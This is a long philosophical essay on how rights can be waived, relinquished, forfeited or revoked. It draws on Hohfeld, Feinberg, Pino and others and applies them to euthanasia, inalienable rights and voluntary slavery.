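# Inalienable, waivable, forfeitable and revocable rights: the different ways a right can be lost

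## What a right consists of and what it means to lose one

A right is an entitlement to act in some way, or to have other people act or refrain from acting in some way. People can lose a right in several different ways. They can give it up, as an owner does when she leaves an old bicycle at the dump. They can lose it by doing wrong, as a motorist does when he loses his licence for driving negligently. Or another party with the authority to do so can take it away, as an employer does when he dismisses a worker and so ends her right to future wages.

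Most of the debate about these cases has used the term "inalienable rights". The American Declaration of Independence lists life and liberty among the "unalienable" rights, and many readers have taken the word to mean that the state may not take them away, while others take it to mean that the holder cannot give them away. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, attributed two centuries of confusion largely to a failure to distinguish giving up a right from forfeiting it and from having the state annul it. The same ambiguity appears in recent proposals to give AI systems rights that last only while the systems behave as required.

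### Hohfeld's four positions

The usual way to analyse what a right consists of comes from the American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that judges used the word "right" for four different legal relations and drew bad inferences as a result. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, for example, Lord Lindley inferred from a man's liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him from doing so. That duty may exist, but it doesn't follow from the liberty.

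| Position | What its holder has | Correlative (the other party's side) | Opposite (what the holder has without it) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Someone else owes her a duty | Duty | No-claim |
| Liberty | She has no duty to refrain from the act | No-claim | Duty to refrain |
| Power | She can create, change or end rights and duties, her own or another's | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | Another party cannot change her rights | Disability | Liability |

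Hohfeld wrote "privilege" and "no-right" where most later writers use "liberty" and "no-claim". The correlative is the same relation described from the other party's side. If a lender has a claim to £100, the borrower has a duty to pay it. A relation in one row does not imply a relation in another, and Lindley went wrong by assuming that it did.

Freedom of movement includes liberties such as walking in the park, Pino's example in *The Puzzle of Inalienable Rights*. The walker has no duty to stay out of the park, so nobody has a claim that she stay out. Normally she has no duty to go there either, so she is at liberty both to go and to stay away. But a liberty can cover only one of these options. A schoolchild has no duty to stay away from school but does have a duty to attend, so the child has only half of what people ordinarily mean by being free to do something.

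A liberty alone gives little protection. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but the owners don't wrong him if one of them holds on to the dish. Similarly, if a walker had only a liberty to walk, anyone able to block her path would be free to do so. In practice, she also has claims against other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* gives the example of a pedestrian on a public street. She may have no specific claim to walk there, but other people's duties not to assault, harass or falsely imprison her secure most of her freedom to do so.

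She also has a power to alter these relations herself. If she promises a friend that she will stay at home on Saturday, she loses her liberty to go out with respect to that friend but keeps it with respect to everyone else. If she pays to be shut in an escape room for an hour, she releases the operator from the duty not to confine her for that time. Having the power to make such a change is different from being permitted to make it. Hohfeld imagines a landowner who has contracted with one man not to sell to another. If he sells anyway, the buyer gets the land, but the landowner has broken a duty. Similarly, a government may have the power to end someone else's right and still act wrongly in ending it.

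She has an immunity against anyone who cannot change her legal position. A neighbour cannot change it by announcing that she must stay indoors, because he lacks the legal power and so is under a "disability". A judge can change it by lawfully sentencing her to prison, so she has a "liability" towards the judge. Here "liability" means exposure to someone's power, not a debt or a duty. Hohfeld cited a Virginia statute under which certain men were "liable" to serve as jurors. They had no duty to serve until the court and the parties took the steps needed to impose one.

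Claims and liberties concern what people do, while powers and immunities concern changes in claims, liberties, and other powers and immunities. Most questions about losing a right are therefore about powers and immunities. Pino points out that a person can hold these towards herself, whereas he treats claims and liberties as relations between different people. This matters for inalienability because a person can have, or lack, the power to end her own rights.

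### Everyday rights are bundles

What people call "a right" is nearly always a combination of these positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses the example of owning a computer. The owner has a liberty to use it and a claim that others leave it alone. She also has powers to lend, abandon or sell it, and an immunity against other people doing any of these on her behalf. Each element has exceptions (she may not use the computer to break into someone else's, and the police may be able to take it as evidence), but these don't change the general structure of the right.

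Pino divides such a bundle into a core and a "protective perimeter". The core consists of the positions that define the right, without which it no longer exists. The perimeter consists of positions that make the core secure or useful, such as the power to go to court over a violation. On his account, a right is extinguished when the positions in its core turn into their opposites, so that a claim becomes a no-claim, or a liberty to do something becomes a duty not to do it. An employee who signs away her power to sue over unpaid wages loses part of the perimeter. She may badly need that power, but her employer still owes her the wages.

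Whether someone has lost a right probably depends a good deal on which parts of it one counts as its core. A parolee who may travel anywhere in his county but may not leave it has lost some liberties and kept others. One could say that he has lost his freedom of movement or that he still has it in a narrower form, and Hohfeld's scheme doesn't settle which. But one can use the scheme to state precisely what has changed, and towards whom, which may be more useful in hard cases than deciding whether the right as a whole has been lost.

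### Moral and legal rights

Legal rights exist because a legislature or court creates them, or recognises a private act such as a contract or will as creating them, and they last as long as the legal rules behind them do. Moral rights rest on moral reasons and can exist before any legislature has acted. Feinberg imagines a country with no law against homicide. He argues that its inhabitants would still have a moral right not to be killed, and a strong moral claim against the legislature to pass such a law.

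So one event can end a legal right and leave the corresponding moral right intact, or the reverse. If a parliament repealed the law of homicide, its citizens would lose a legal claim, but on Feinberg's view they would keep the moral one and also have a grievance against parliament. Someone who reports that a group "lost its rights" under a regime may mean legal rights, which the regime removed, or moral rights, which it merely refused to honour.

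Hohfeld wrote for lawyers, and Pino confines his argument to legal rights, leaving open whether it extends to moral ones. Hohfeld's four positions seem to carry over to morality fairly easily, since people exercise moral powers when they make promises or give consent outside the law. It is less clear that anyone has a moral power to end another person's moral rights by decision, as a legislature can end legal ones.

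### Overriding a right does not end it

Feinberg describes a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard in high mountain country. She finds a cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter. She smashes a window, shelters there for three days, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone would agree that she acts rightly and that she owes the owner compensation for the window, the food and the furniture.

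The second judgement is important because it depends on the owner still having his property right. If that right had lapsed when the storm began, the hiker might feel sorry for him or send him a present, but she wouldn't owe him compensation. Feinberg concludes that the owner kept his right throughout and that the hiker was justified in acting against it. In terms he borrows from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, she *infringed* the right, which means acting against it with or without justification, but did not *violate* it, which means infringing it wrongly.

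Some philosophers, called specificationists, reject this description. They hold that a right, stated in full, already contains its exceptions, so the cabin owner never had a right against people in mortal danger. Critics reply that nobody could list all the exceptions, and that a right which already includes the answer to every conflict cannot help anyone find the answer. They also argue that the owner is owed compensation, which a specificationist could explain by saying that his full right is against *unpaid* use in emergencies. On either view, the owner loses no right in the storm. His right either gives way for three days or was always too narrow to cover the case, and he has the same right on the fourth day as on the first.

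Compensation is also a rough test for telling an overridden right from one that is missing, which Feinberg illustrates with a pair of cases from Thomson. A man drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can save your life only by destroying the tank. You owe the child's parents something because you infringed the child's right to life, but you owe the driver's heirs nothing. The fact that nobody owes the driver compensation shows that you infringed no right of his. It doesn't show that he once had such a right and forfeited it by attacking, since the right to life may never have covered people who are attacking others. Feinberg leaves both readings open.

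### Losing one right and losing standing

A being has standing if others owe it duties, and so can wrong it by breaking them. A man who breaks a promise wrongs the person he made it to, and owes that person an apology and perhaps more, whereas a rich man who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular.

A person can lose a right as important as the right not to be killed and still be someone to whom others owe duties. Feinberg imagines a legal system in which a person may sell someone else the permanent right to kill him, with the money going to third parties in advance. The seller then has no claim to his life against the buyer, but he isn't the buyer's slave. He can still own property and go where he likes, and the buyer would wrong him by stealing his coat.

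Philosophers disagree about what gives a being standing to hold rights. Will theorists see a right as a form of control over another's duty, so they have to deny rights to infants and animals. Interest theorists can include both because they think rights serve the holder's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dead people, rivers and AI networks among the contested candidates. On either theory, standing depends on what a being is like, and a person who sells a house or commits a burglary still has interests and makes choices. An adult who falls into a coma is a harder case for will theorists, who may have to accept that she has lost her standing even though nobody did anything to end it.

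### Three routes of loss

Some rights end because the holder dies or a fixed term runs out. All other losses result from someone's actions. In *Rewriting rights*, Jørgensen (2025) groups promising, consenting and attacking someone as ways people "rewrite" their rights. The grouping is useful, but attacking fits Hohfeld's scheme less neatly than promising and consenting do.

Hohfeld described a power as control, by an act of will, over a change in legal relations. By that definition a burglar exercises a power, since he acts voluntarily and his legal position changes, but hardly anyone would describe burglary that way. We could require that the person intend the legal change, but a homeless man who commits a crime in order to be sent to prison does intend it, and he still doesn't seem to be using a legal power. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a better test, under which an act exercises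 a power only if the law gives it its effect because people can be expected to do it only for the sake of that effect. Signing a contract meets this test, but burglary does not, even when a particular burglar wants to go to prison.

A person forfeits a right by doing something wrong, and the loss follows under a moral or legal rule, not from her using a power to end the right. Sometimes the loss follows at once. In Hohfeld's example, a man who assaults another ends the victim's duty not to use force against him, to the extent that self-defence requires. In other cases the wrong only gives somebody else the power to take the right away. Feinberg's negligent motorist still has his licence when he leaves the scene, but he now has a liability to lose it, and the state may use its power to take it away a week later.

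| Route | Who brings the loss about | Does it take fault? | Does it take intention? | Position that makes it possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relinquishing | The holder | No | Yes, the holder must mean to give the right up | The holder's power over her own right |
| Forfeiting | The holder, by doing wrong | Yes, the holder's | No intention to lose the right | No power of the holder's; her wrong ends the right at once or creates a liability |
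| Revocation | Another party | Only if that party's power depends on it | Yes, the other party must mean to withdraw the right | The other party's power and the holder's matching liability |

The table omits waiving because a person who waives a right, in the ordinary sense, releases others from a duty but keeps the right.

A right may be open to all, some or none of these routes, which makes eight possible combinations. On the classic view of John Locke and the English jurist William Blackstone, a person could forfeit the right to life but could not give it away. The right to a minimum wage can be inalienable, in that no worker has the power to sign it away, even though the legislature that introduced it can repeal it. Feinberg allows that there might be rights that their holders cannot give up and others cannot withdraw, and thinks some of the American founders may have believed in such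 rights. Whether a right is revocable also depends on who is trying to revoke it. A computer's owner has an immunity against her neighbours but may have none against a court.

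## Waiving a right and giving it up for good

A landowner can let a stranger picnic in her field, or she can sell him the field. Either way, he no longer has a duty to stay off it. But she can withdraw her permission and make him leave, which she can't do after a sale. In Feinberg's terms, giving permission *waives* her right to keep him out and selling the field *relinquishes* it. Feinberg argues that we can't tell what the doctrine of inalienable rights implies about suicide and euthanasia until we separate the two.

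A landowner uses a power over her own rights both when she lets someone onto her field and when she sells it. When she lets someone on, she waives her claim against him and so releases him from his duty to keep out. She still has the same claim against everyone else, and she can restore his duty by withdrawing her permission. When she sells, she ends both her claim and her power to restore it, so she can get the field back only if the new owner agrees.

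Not using a right is different from waiving it or giving it up. If a woman has the right to move to Chicago but stays at home, she releases nobody from a duty, since other people still must not stop her from going. Feinberg still groups not using a right with waiving it, because in both cases the holder is free to decide either way.

Giving up a right also differs from giving up the thing it is a right to. Suppose a man sells everything he owns and gives the money away. He still has the right to acquire property, so if someone gives him a coat tomorrow, the coat is his. To give up the right itself, he would need a legal system that let him renounce ownership for good. He could then hold objects and occupy places but never own them. A monk would be in this position if he had asked the state to enforce his vow of poverty permanently and it did so.

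### From the locked room to the contract to kill

Feinberg applies the same contrast to liberty. A man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for someone to bring food at nine every morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours to get out. Feinberg says the man has waived all his liberty for a period but kept his right to it.

By his own definition, though, the man hardly waives anything, because he releases nobody from a duty. A neighbour who nailed the door shut would still wrong him. He can't get out until nine the next morning because the door is locked, not because anyone's duties to him have changed. The example shows that a person can lose his liberty and keep his right to it, but it isn't a very good example of waiver.

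In the contrasting case, a man contracts to become another person's slave permanently, in return for, say, a million dollars paid in advance to a cause he favours. A kind master might let him wander about all day, so he could easily have more actual freedom than the man in the locked room. But he has it only while the master allows it, and he has no power to end the arrangement. (Whether any such contract could be binding is a separate dispute.)

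The right to life is harder to fit into this pattern. Feinberg's example of a temporary case, which Don E. Scheid suggested to him, is a community's spring rite. The community encourages, but doesn't require, all its men of a certain age to take part. They go into a large forest with knives, clubs, bows and arrows, and for one hour each tries to stay alive and kill as many of the others as he can. Every player releases every other from the duty not to kill him. Nobody can take this release back before the hour is up, when the duty returns automatically. Presumably a spectator who shot a player would still be a murderer, since the players released only each other.

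By contrast, in Feinberg's earlier example of a contract to kill, a person permanently gives up his right to life by selling someone else the right to kill him. If the buyer is benevolent, the seller might live for decades without that right and die a natural death.

| Arrangement | What the person gives up | What brings it back | What he or she has in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inviting a stranger onto one's land | The claim that this stranger keep out | A change of mind, at any moment | The same claim against everyone else, and the power to end the permission |
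| Locked room | The practical ability to leave | The next delivery | All claims against other people |
| Spring rite | The claim not to be killed by the other players | The end of the hour | The claim against everyone outside the game |
| Slavery contract | The claim to liberty, permanently | Nothing, unless the master agrees | Such freedom as the master allows |
| Contract to kill | The claim not to be killed by the buyer, permanently | Nothing, unless the buyer agrees | Property, freedom of movement, and claims against everyone else |

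### Weak and strong waiver

Feinberg thinks that the spring rite and the contract to kill differ only in how long they bind a person who changes her mind. One could stretch the hour to a year and then to fifty years without the arrangement becoming a different kind of thing. He therefore describes the rite as waiver in a "strong" sense, which is really short-term renunciation. In the "weak" sense, which he considers more natural, the person can cancel the waiver at any point by changing her mind. His example is a living will, a document in which someone refuses life-prolonging treatment in advance.

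Strong waiver and relinquishing seem to differ only in duration, but weak and strong waiver differ in whether the holder can revoke the waiver, which is a yes-or-no matter. Suppose a player drops his bow after ten minutes and shouts that he is out. If the rules let players withdraw, anyone who then kills him violates his right to life, and if they don't, the killer is within the rules. The game is planned to last an hour in both cases. Feinberg wavers about strong waiver, writing that the players keep the right to life throughout the game and, a page later, that they can repossess it when the game is over. It is probably clearer to call strong waiver "temporary relinquishing" and keep "waiver" for the revocable kind.

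In medical research, a volunteer who lets a researcher take her blood waives her claim not to be touched, and her "right to withdraw" is the power to revoke that waiver. Codes of research ethics generally protect this power. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* collects relevant provisions, including the Declaration of Helsinki's requirement that researchers tell participants they may withdraw consent at any time without reprisal.

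Chwang, in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), argues that volunteers should sometimes be able to give up the right to withdraw. He imagines a study of a safe but very expensive drug whose effect is measured over five minutes by a clip on the finger. If anybody removes the clip early, the study loses the statistical power it needs, so the researcher can't run it unless the volunteers bind themselves to stay. Chwang thinks they may do so, because being able to trade a right away is valuable to its holder. Forbidding the trade also might not serve the volunteers' interests, since they could be better off in the study than without it.

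In effect, Chwang's volunteers turn a weak waiver into a strong one for five minutes. He also describes an intermediate arrangement in which a volunteer may leave but has agreed to pay a penalty if she does. This is often easier to enforce, since collecting a fine is simpler than making someone turn up for a blood test. Chwang treats "alienating" and "waiving" as synonyms, and on that usage a claim is alienable if its holder may permit even one blood sample. Feinberg would say that someone who permits the sample has alienated nothing, because she can still tell the researcher to stop.

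### Rights that one has to exercise

The rights discussed so far leave the holder free to use them or not. Feinberg calls such rights *discretionary*. If someone has a discretionary right to do something, she also has a right not to do it, and other people have a duty not to interfere with her choice. The holder of a *mandatory* right has a duty to do what she has a right to do. Other people must make it possible for her to do it and not get in her way, but they have no duty to let her do anything else.

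Schooling is the standard example, which Feinberg takes from the philosopher Martin Golding. A child has a claim to a school place and to teaching, but also has a duty to attend, and therefore has no power to waive the claim. If a ten-year-old announces that he releases the local authority from its duty to educate him, the authority still has that duty and he still has to attend.

Some people find the idea of a right that one must exercise paradoxical. They might try to avoid the paradox by saying that a child's duty to attend school comes from other people's rights, because everyone has a claim to live in an educated society. In that case, the other members of society could in theory release him from the duty. Feinberg considers this coherent but thinks that people usually use "the right to education" to mean each child's claim to his own education.

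He also argues that any duty can look like a right to someone barred from performing it. A citizen who has to cancel a holiday for jury service will probably call it a duty, but women demanded it as a right when the law excluded them from juries. He is uneasy about mandatory rights because they are paternalistic. They assume that a benefit is so important that nobody could have good reason to forgo it. That assumption is plausible for children's schooling, but he considers it demeaning when applied to competent adults.

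### Euthanasia and an inalienable right to life

The distinction matters for a simple argument against assisted death, which the lecture notes *An Inalienable Right to Life* set out. According to the argument, I must renounce my right to life to bring about my own death. That right is inalienable, so I cannot rightly renounce it. Therefore I cannot rightly kill myself, and nobody may help me.

Feinberg rejects the first step. He sets suicide aside because it also raises the question of whether a person can have a claim against herself, and considers a patient who asks a friend to end her life painlessly. If her right to life is discretionary, she waives it by releasing that friend from his duty not to kill her. Everyone else still has that duty, so a burglar who shot her that afternoon would violate her right. She gives up her life while keeping the right to decide about it. Feinberg concludes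 that voluntary euthanasia is compatible with an inalienable right to life.

A patient can waive her right to life by requesting euthanasia only if the right is discretionary. If it is mandatory, she has a duty to stay alive, and her request releases nobody from the duty not to kill her. The lecture notes criticise the philosopher Jeff McMahan for overlooking this when he argued that euthanasia cannot violate the right to life because rights can be waived. They also object to Feinberg's calling the mandatory view "paternalist", which they regard as an insult rather than an argument. Wolfe (2018), a political philosopher, treats the word "unalienable" in the Declaration of Independence as decisive against euthanasia. This apparently requires reading the word as applying to life itself and not only to the right to it.

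In *Carter c. Canada (Procureur général)* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a criminal ban on helping people to die infringed the rights of competent adults who ask for a doctor's help because a grievous and irremediable condition causes them intolerable suffering. The court rejected the idea that individuals cannot waive their right to life, reasoning that this would create a "duty to live" and cast doubt on the legality of any consent to the refusal or withdrawal of life-saving treatment.

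This second point is strong, because very few people think a doctor must keep a competent patient on a ventilator against her will. But it may not settle the matter. Feinberg's right to life has two parts, a claim not to be killed and a claim to be rescued from impending death. Someone could consistently hold that a patient can waive the claim to rescue, and so refuse the ventilator, but can't waive the claim not to be killed. They would then need to explain why only the claim to rescue can be waived.

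### Death cannot be undone

Euthanasia is hard to describe as a waiver because death is permanent. Someone who gives away her money can earn more, and someone who leaves a locked room regains her liberty, but a patient who has died cannot change her mind. Feinberg concedes this asymmetry. He answers that to waive the right to life is to release someone from the duty not to kill, which a person can do for a limited time. All the players in the spring rite waive the right, even if none of them dies. In euthanasia, the patient can withdraw her permission at any moment until the doctor acts.

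A patient who agrees to let a doctor end their life has only waived the right to life, so if the patient has a change of mind, the doctor has a duty to stop. A person who signs a contract giving a buyer the right to kill them has given up the right for good, so the buyer may go ahead even if that person objects. If both change their minds and are then killed, only the patient has been wronged, even though death is equally permanent for both.

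In many ordinary waivers, too, a person can revoke the permission but can't undo what was already done under it. A patient can withdraw her consent to an amputation until the surgeon starts cutting. *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* describes long-running research projects in six countries that let participants withdraw their data and samples, except for any that researchers have already used and analysed.

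The living will is an awkward example of weak waiver, though Feinberg himself uses it as one. Its signer can revoke it while she is competent, but doctors usually act on it when she is unconscious or confused. By then she still formally has the power to revoke it but can't use it, so in practice her waiver may have become a strong one.

### What makes a waiver valid

Because a waiver is the use of a power, an attempt to waive can fail. If a patient signs a consent form because her nephew has threatened her, the doctor still has a duty not to kill her. If he kills her without knowing of the threat, he may not be to blame, but he still infringes her right. A waiver is valid only if the person has the capacity to make the decision, knows what she is waiving, and acts voluntarily.

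The trial judge in *Carter* applied these conditions. She would have allowed assisted death only for gravely ill people who were competent, fully informed, free from coercion and not ambivalent. To be fully informed, a patient had to know her diagnosis and prognosis and have heard about all reasonable treatment options, including palliative care.

It is doubtful that the players in the spring rite take part voluntarily. Feinberg points to the pressure of public opinion, the disgrace of staying at home, and some players' knowledge that they are worse fighters than others. He thinks the state could ban the rite for this reason, and also because a community shouldn't lose so many of its young men and their families shouldn't be left without support. He doesn't think such a ban would cancel the discretionary right to life, any more than a speed limit cancels the right to liberty.

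Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes the standard of voluntariness that Feinberg developed in his later book *Harm to Self*. Coercion, factual mistakes, faulty reasoning, haste and an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking can all make a choice less voluntary. A man who takes poison because he thinks it is salt, for example, doesn't voluntarily poison himself. A choice need only be voluntary enough, but the threshold rises with the size of the possible harm and with how hard it would be to reverse. The permanence of death therefore doesn't rule out waiving the right to life, but the choice has to meet a much higher standard than a decision to lend someone a bicycle.

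Some people doubt that dying patients can meet such a standard. The philosopher J. David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, accepts that respect for a person's dignity can require others to help him die. But he opposes entitling patients to choose euthanasia, because he thinks the conditions that destroy a patient's dignity are likely to damage his capacity for rational choice too. This is partly an empirical claim, and the *Carter* trial judge heard evidence on it from doctors and experts in patient assessment. She found that doctors can reliably assess competence, even for life-and-death decisions, and can detect coercion, undue influence and ambivalence. Her finding is evidence against presuming that dying patients in general lack capacity, but it doesn't show how many would fail the assessment.

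Later regret doesn't make a waiver invalid. On the standard Arneson describes, validity depends on the quality of the choice when the person makes it. Young people who take up smoking with full knowledge of the risks choose voluntarily, even if most of them will regret it at sixty. Similarly, if a landowner tells a lunch guest at two o'clock to leave, she ends his permission from then on, but the time he has already spent there doesn't become trespass.

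Arneson himself thinks this approach gives voluntariness too much weight, since a great deal can depend on whether a choice falls just above or just below the threshold. He would support a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season for their own good, even if every hiker who refused knew the risk, carried insurance and would cause the hunters no distress by getting shot. One can agree and still think these hikers validly waived any complaint against a careful hunter who hits one of them by accident.

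## Rights the holder cannot give away

A landowner uses a power over her own right when she sells a field or lets a stranger picnic in it. A right is inalienable if its holder has no power to relinquish or transfer it. Even if the holder sincerely declares in a signed document that she is giving it up, other people still owe her what they owed her before. Hohfeld calls this lack of power a "disability".

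An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give away, but many readers of the Declaration of Independence take the word to mean that the government cannot remove the right. Rogers, in *Rights You Can't Give Away*, finds that his students usually read it this way too, and asks them whether the government may then take away alienable rights. It may not. A bicycle's owner can give it away, but a policeman who takes it without permission is still a thief. Human-rights documents also use "inalienable" to mean that everyone has the right. The blog essay *Inalienable Rights* (2020) quotes a letter in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights calls human rights the inalienable entitlements of all people, at all times and in all places. This description leaves open whether a person could give one of these rights away.

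In a book defending inalienable rights, McConnell (2000) emphasises that these rights limit their holders, because even a holder's consent doesn't justify others in infringing the right. This may seem an odd sort of benefit, and some philosophers doubt that such rights are possible.

### Having no power and having no permission

Pino distinguishes strong from weak inalienability. Suppose a worker signs a contract for less than the legal minimum wage. If her right is strongly inalienable, the signature has no effect on it, and her employer still owes her the difference. If it is weakly inalienable, she has the power to give up her claim but no liberty to use it. Her signature is then valid in principle, although the law may soften or cancel the result by refusing to enforce the agreement or by awarding her compensation.

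Only strong inalienability fits the definition above. The weak version forbids people to give up a right but leaves them able to do so, much as a contract forbade Hohfeld's landowner to sell his land. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a worker is in roughly the same position whether a court won't enforce her surrender of a right or the surrender failed in the first place. But she breaches a duty by signing under the weak version, while under the strong version she signs something that has no effect, without breaching any duty.

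### Inalienable in possession, inalienable in exercise

Pino also distinguishes two ways a right can be inalienable. It is inalienable *in possession* if the holder cannot end the right itself, and inalienable *in exercise* if she cannot decline to use or enjoy it. The second is roughly what Feinberg means by a mandatory right. Pino applies both ideas to two employment rights.

| | Minimum wage | Maternity leave |
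| --- | --- | --- |
| Inalienable in possession | The employee has no power to cancel her employer's duty to pay at least the minimum | The employee has no power to end her claim to be given leave |
| Inalienable in exercise | She may not accept less, and may have to sue if she gets less | She may not decline the leave, and may have to take action if her employer withholds it |

A right can be inalienable in possession without being inalienable in exercise. An employee might be unable to sign away her claim to maternity leave but still be free to stay at work. The reverse is also possible, but Pino thinks it would be odd, since the law would require someone to use a right that it allowed her to give up.

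Pino argues that only inalienability in possession is compatible with having a right. If a right is inalienable in exercise, its holder has no liberty to leave it unused. Without that liberty, she has a duty to accept what other people owe her, and perhaps also to demand it and to take action if they don't provide it. A house owner has duties too, such as paying property tax, but these follow from her having the right, whereas the duties Pino has in mind concern the enjoyment of the right itself. Because these duties leave her no choice about enjoying it, he concludes that she has "a set of duties in disguise" rather than a right. He thinks inalienability in possession is different, because someone with no power to end her own right has an immunity against herself, and an immunity is a kind of right.

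This conclusion seems too strong for claims. The schoolchild who must attend school also has a claim to a school place. If the local authority turns him away, it wrongs him, whereas if he had only a duty to attend, being turned away would excuse him. Pino accepts that a claim and a duty can coexist without contradiction, but he is reluctant to count the duty as part of the right, because people ordinarily think of rights and duties as different things. Even if the duty isn't a right, though, the claim that accompanies it can still be one.

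Pino's argument works better for liberties. If the law requires a citizen to vote, saying that she is also at liberty to vote adds nothing. She keeps some related rights, such as her claim that officials count her ballot, but she is no longer free to choose whether to vote. Pino suspects that people call such duties "rights" because a duty is burdensome and a right sounds like a gift. That is a reasonable warning about laws that governments advertise as giving people new rights.

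Pino's category of inalienability in exercise also groups together being unable to waive a right and having a duty to exercise it. A person can be unable to waive a right, even for an hour, without having any duty to exercise it. Kurki (2016), in *Hohfeldian Infinities*, imagines a constitutional amendment that forbids the residents of a country to torture one another and makes this duty non-waivable. A resident who begs his neighbour to torture him therefore doesn't release the neighbour from the duty. But he doesn't break any duty of his own by asking, and he needn't do anything to enjoy the right. He only lacks the power to waive it, which by Pino's own reasoning gives him an immunity.

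Most rights called inalienable are probably less strict than this. Pino notes that an inalienable right to privacy doesn't stop anyone from giving interviews or publishing a memoir. A celebrity can tell a journalist about her divorce on Monday and refuse to discuss it on Tuesday, but she can't sell the journalist a permanent right to know.

### Will theory and interest theory

Inalienable rights are a problem for the will theory, which sees a right as control over another person's duty. A creditor can cancel a debt, but someone with an inalienable right seems to have no such control. Pino reports that H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher most closely associated with the theory, conceded that it couldn't account for inalienable rights and so might be limited as a general theory of rights. Nigel Simmonds has tried to adapt the theory to include such rights.

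The problem is more serious for some kinds of inalienability than for others. A woman who can't sell her liberty, but can agree to be shut in an escape room, has considerable control over the operator's duty not to confine her. She lacks only the power to give up that control permanently. A will theorist can presumably call this a right. It is harder for the theorist to call protection from torture a right, because the protected person has no control over whether his neighbour has a duty not to torture him.

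Unlike Hart, the political philosopher Hillel Steiner denies that any right can be inalienable. Kurki sets out the argument, which Steiner published in *Directed Duties and Inalienable Rights* (2013). Suppose Red has a duty not to assault Blue, and Blue has no power to waive it. This lack of power is a disability, and every disability has a matching immunity. Steiner thinks that nobody can have rights against herself, so he gives this immunity to a third person, Green. If Green can waive it, Green can release Blue from her disability, and Blue can then waive Red's duty, so her right was alienable after all. If Green can't waive it, Green also has a disability, someone else must have the matching immunity, and the same question arises about them. Either the series ends with someone who can waive, in which case a chain of waivers would allow Blue to waive Red's duty, or it never ends. Steiner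 rejects an endless series because there wouldn't be enough time or people to establish whether anyone had waived the right.

Kurki replies that the immunity belongs to Blue and Red, whose relation would change, not to Green. If Blue couldn't have powers over her own position, she couldn't make a promise or waive anything. And if she can have such powers, she can also lack them.

He accepts that the series has no end but thinks this is harmless. A traffic officer may have the power to make a driver stop, a commissioner the power to dismiss the officer, and a mayor the power to dismiss the commissioner. We can always ask who can change the last position, whether the right is alienable or inalienable. We also do not have to work through the series to find out whether a right is inalienable. The imaginary torture amendment also forbids its own repeal, and a rule that nobody may release anyone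 from a duty covers every step at once.

Biasetti, in *Infinite Regress and Hohfeld* (2015), also rejects what he calls Steiner's "impossibility theorem", but he thinks the endless series is a real defect in Hohfeld's scheme and proposes amending the scheme. Given Kurki's answer, that amendment seems unnecessary for making sense of inalienable rights, since we state rules with words like "nobody" all the time.

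Steiner's argument is also doubtful when Green *can* waive. Suppose Green is a legislature that could pass a law allowing people to consent to assault. Until it does, Blue can't release Red. Her right is inalienable today, and the legislature's power means only that this could change.

Interest theorists have much less trouble explaining inalienable rights. On their view, a person's interest may be so important that she should have no power to give up the right protecting it. This risks paternalism. Steiner objects that interest theory allows other people to exercise someone's rights on her behalf, and Pino, who favours a version of the theory, accepts that inalienable rights can introduce paternalism unnoticed.

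The theory has a partial safeguard, because it counts an immunity as a right only if the immunity typically serves the holder's interests. Pino gives the example of a slave whom the law bars from inheriting or becoming a citizen. Nobody can change his position in these respects, but he hardly has a right to be excluded. The same test applies to a worker's inability to sign away the minimum wage. This inability protects her if it gets her better pay, but it is hard to call it her right if it only keeps her out of work.

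A right can be inalienable for reasons other than doubt about the holder's judgement. If every worker could give up the minimum wage, employers could refuse to hire anyone who didn't. A worker who understands her own interests might therefore want nobody, including herself, to be able to give it up. Pino mentions the right to vote as another case, because the public as well as the voter has an interest in her keeping it.

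### Selling oneself into slavery

Most modern arguments for and against inalienable rights concern a competent adult who sells himself into slavery. Ellerman (2024) reviews historical and modern writers who would allow slavery if it rested on genuine consent, and others who defended autocratic government on the same grounds. The fact that actual slavery rested on force does not refute the writers who would allow slavery by consent, because they are not defending forced slavery.

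A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, explains why it might matter outside philosophy whether liberty is inalienable. If people can give up their liberty, as the Egyptians do in the Bible when they sell theirs to Pharaoh during a famine, a community might have consented to its own servitude long ago. A critic would then have to check for such an agreement before calling the community's government despotic, which she wouldn't need to do if liberty were inalienable. This is a good reason to want liberty to be inalienable, but it doesn't show that it is.

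The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. In *Inalienable Right, Alienable Property and Freedom of Choice*, Andrew (1985) interprets this view as based on treating rights as property. On this interpretation, a person owns his rights, including the right to liberty, just as he owns his computer, so he may sell them to any willing buyer.

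Nozick's argument is weakest in the step from having a right to being able to sell it. Andrew distinguishes possessing something from owning it as private property, and only private property includes a title to sell. A tenant possesses her flat and can keep strangers out, but she can't sell it. Hohfeld's scheme supports the same objection, because a claim against other people doesn't imply a power to transfer it. Nozick's defenders therefore need a further reason to think the right to liberty includes a power to sell it. They could say that a person who can't sell his liberty is less free than one who can.

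John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom gives us no reason to uphold a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we let people make their own choices because we value their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all his future liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

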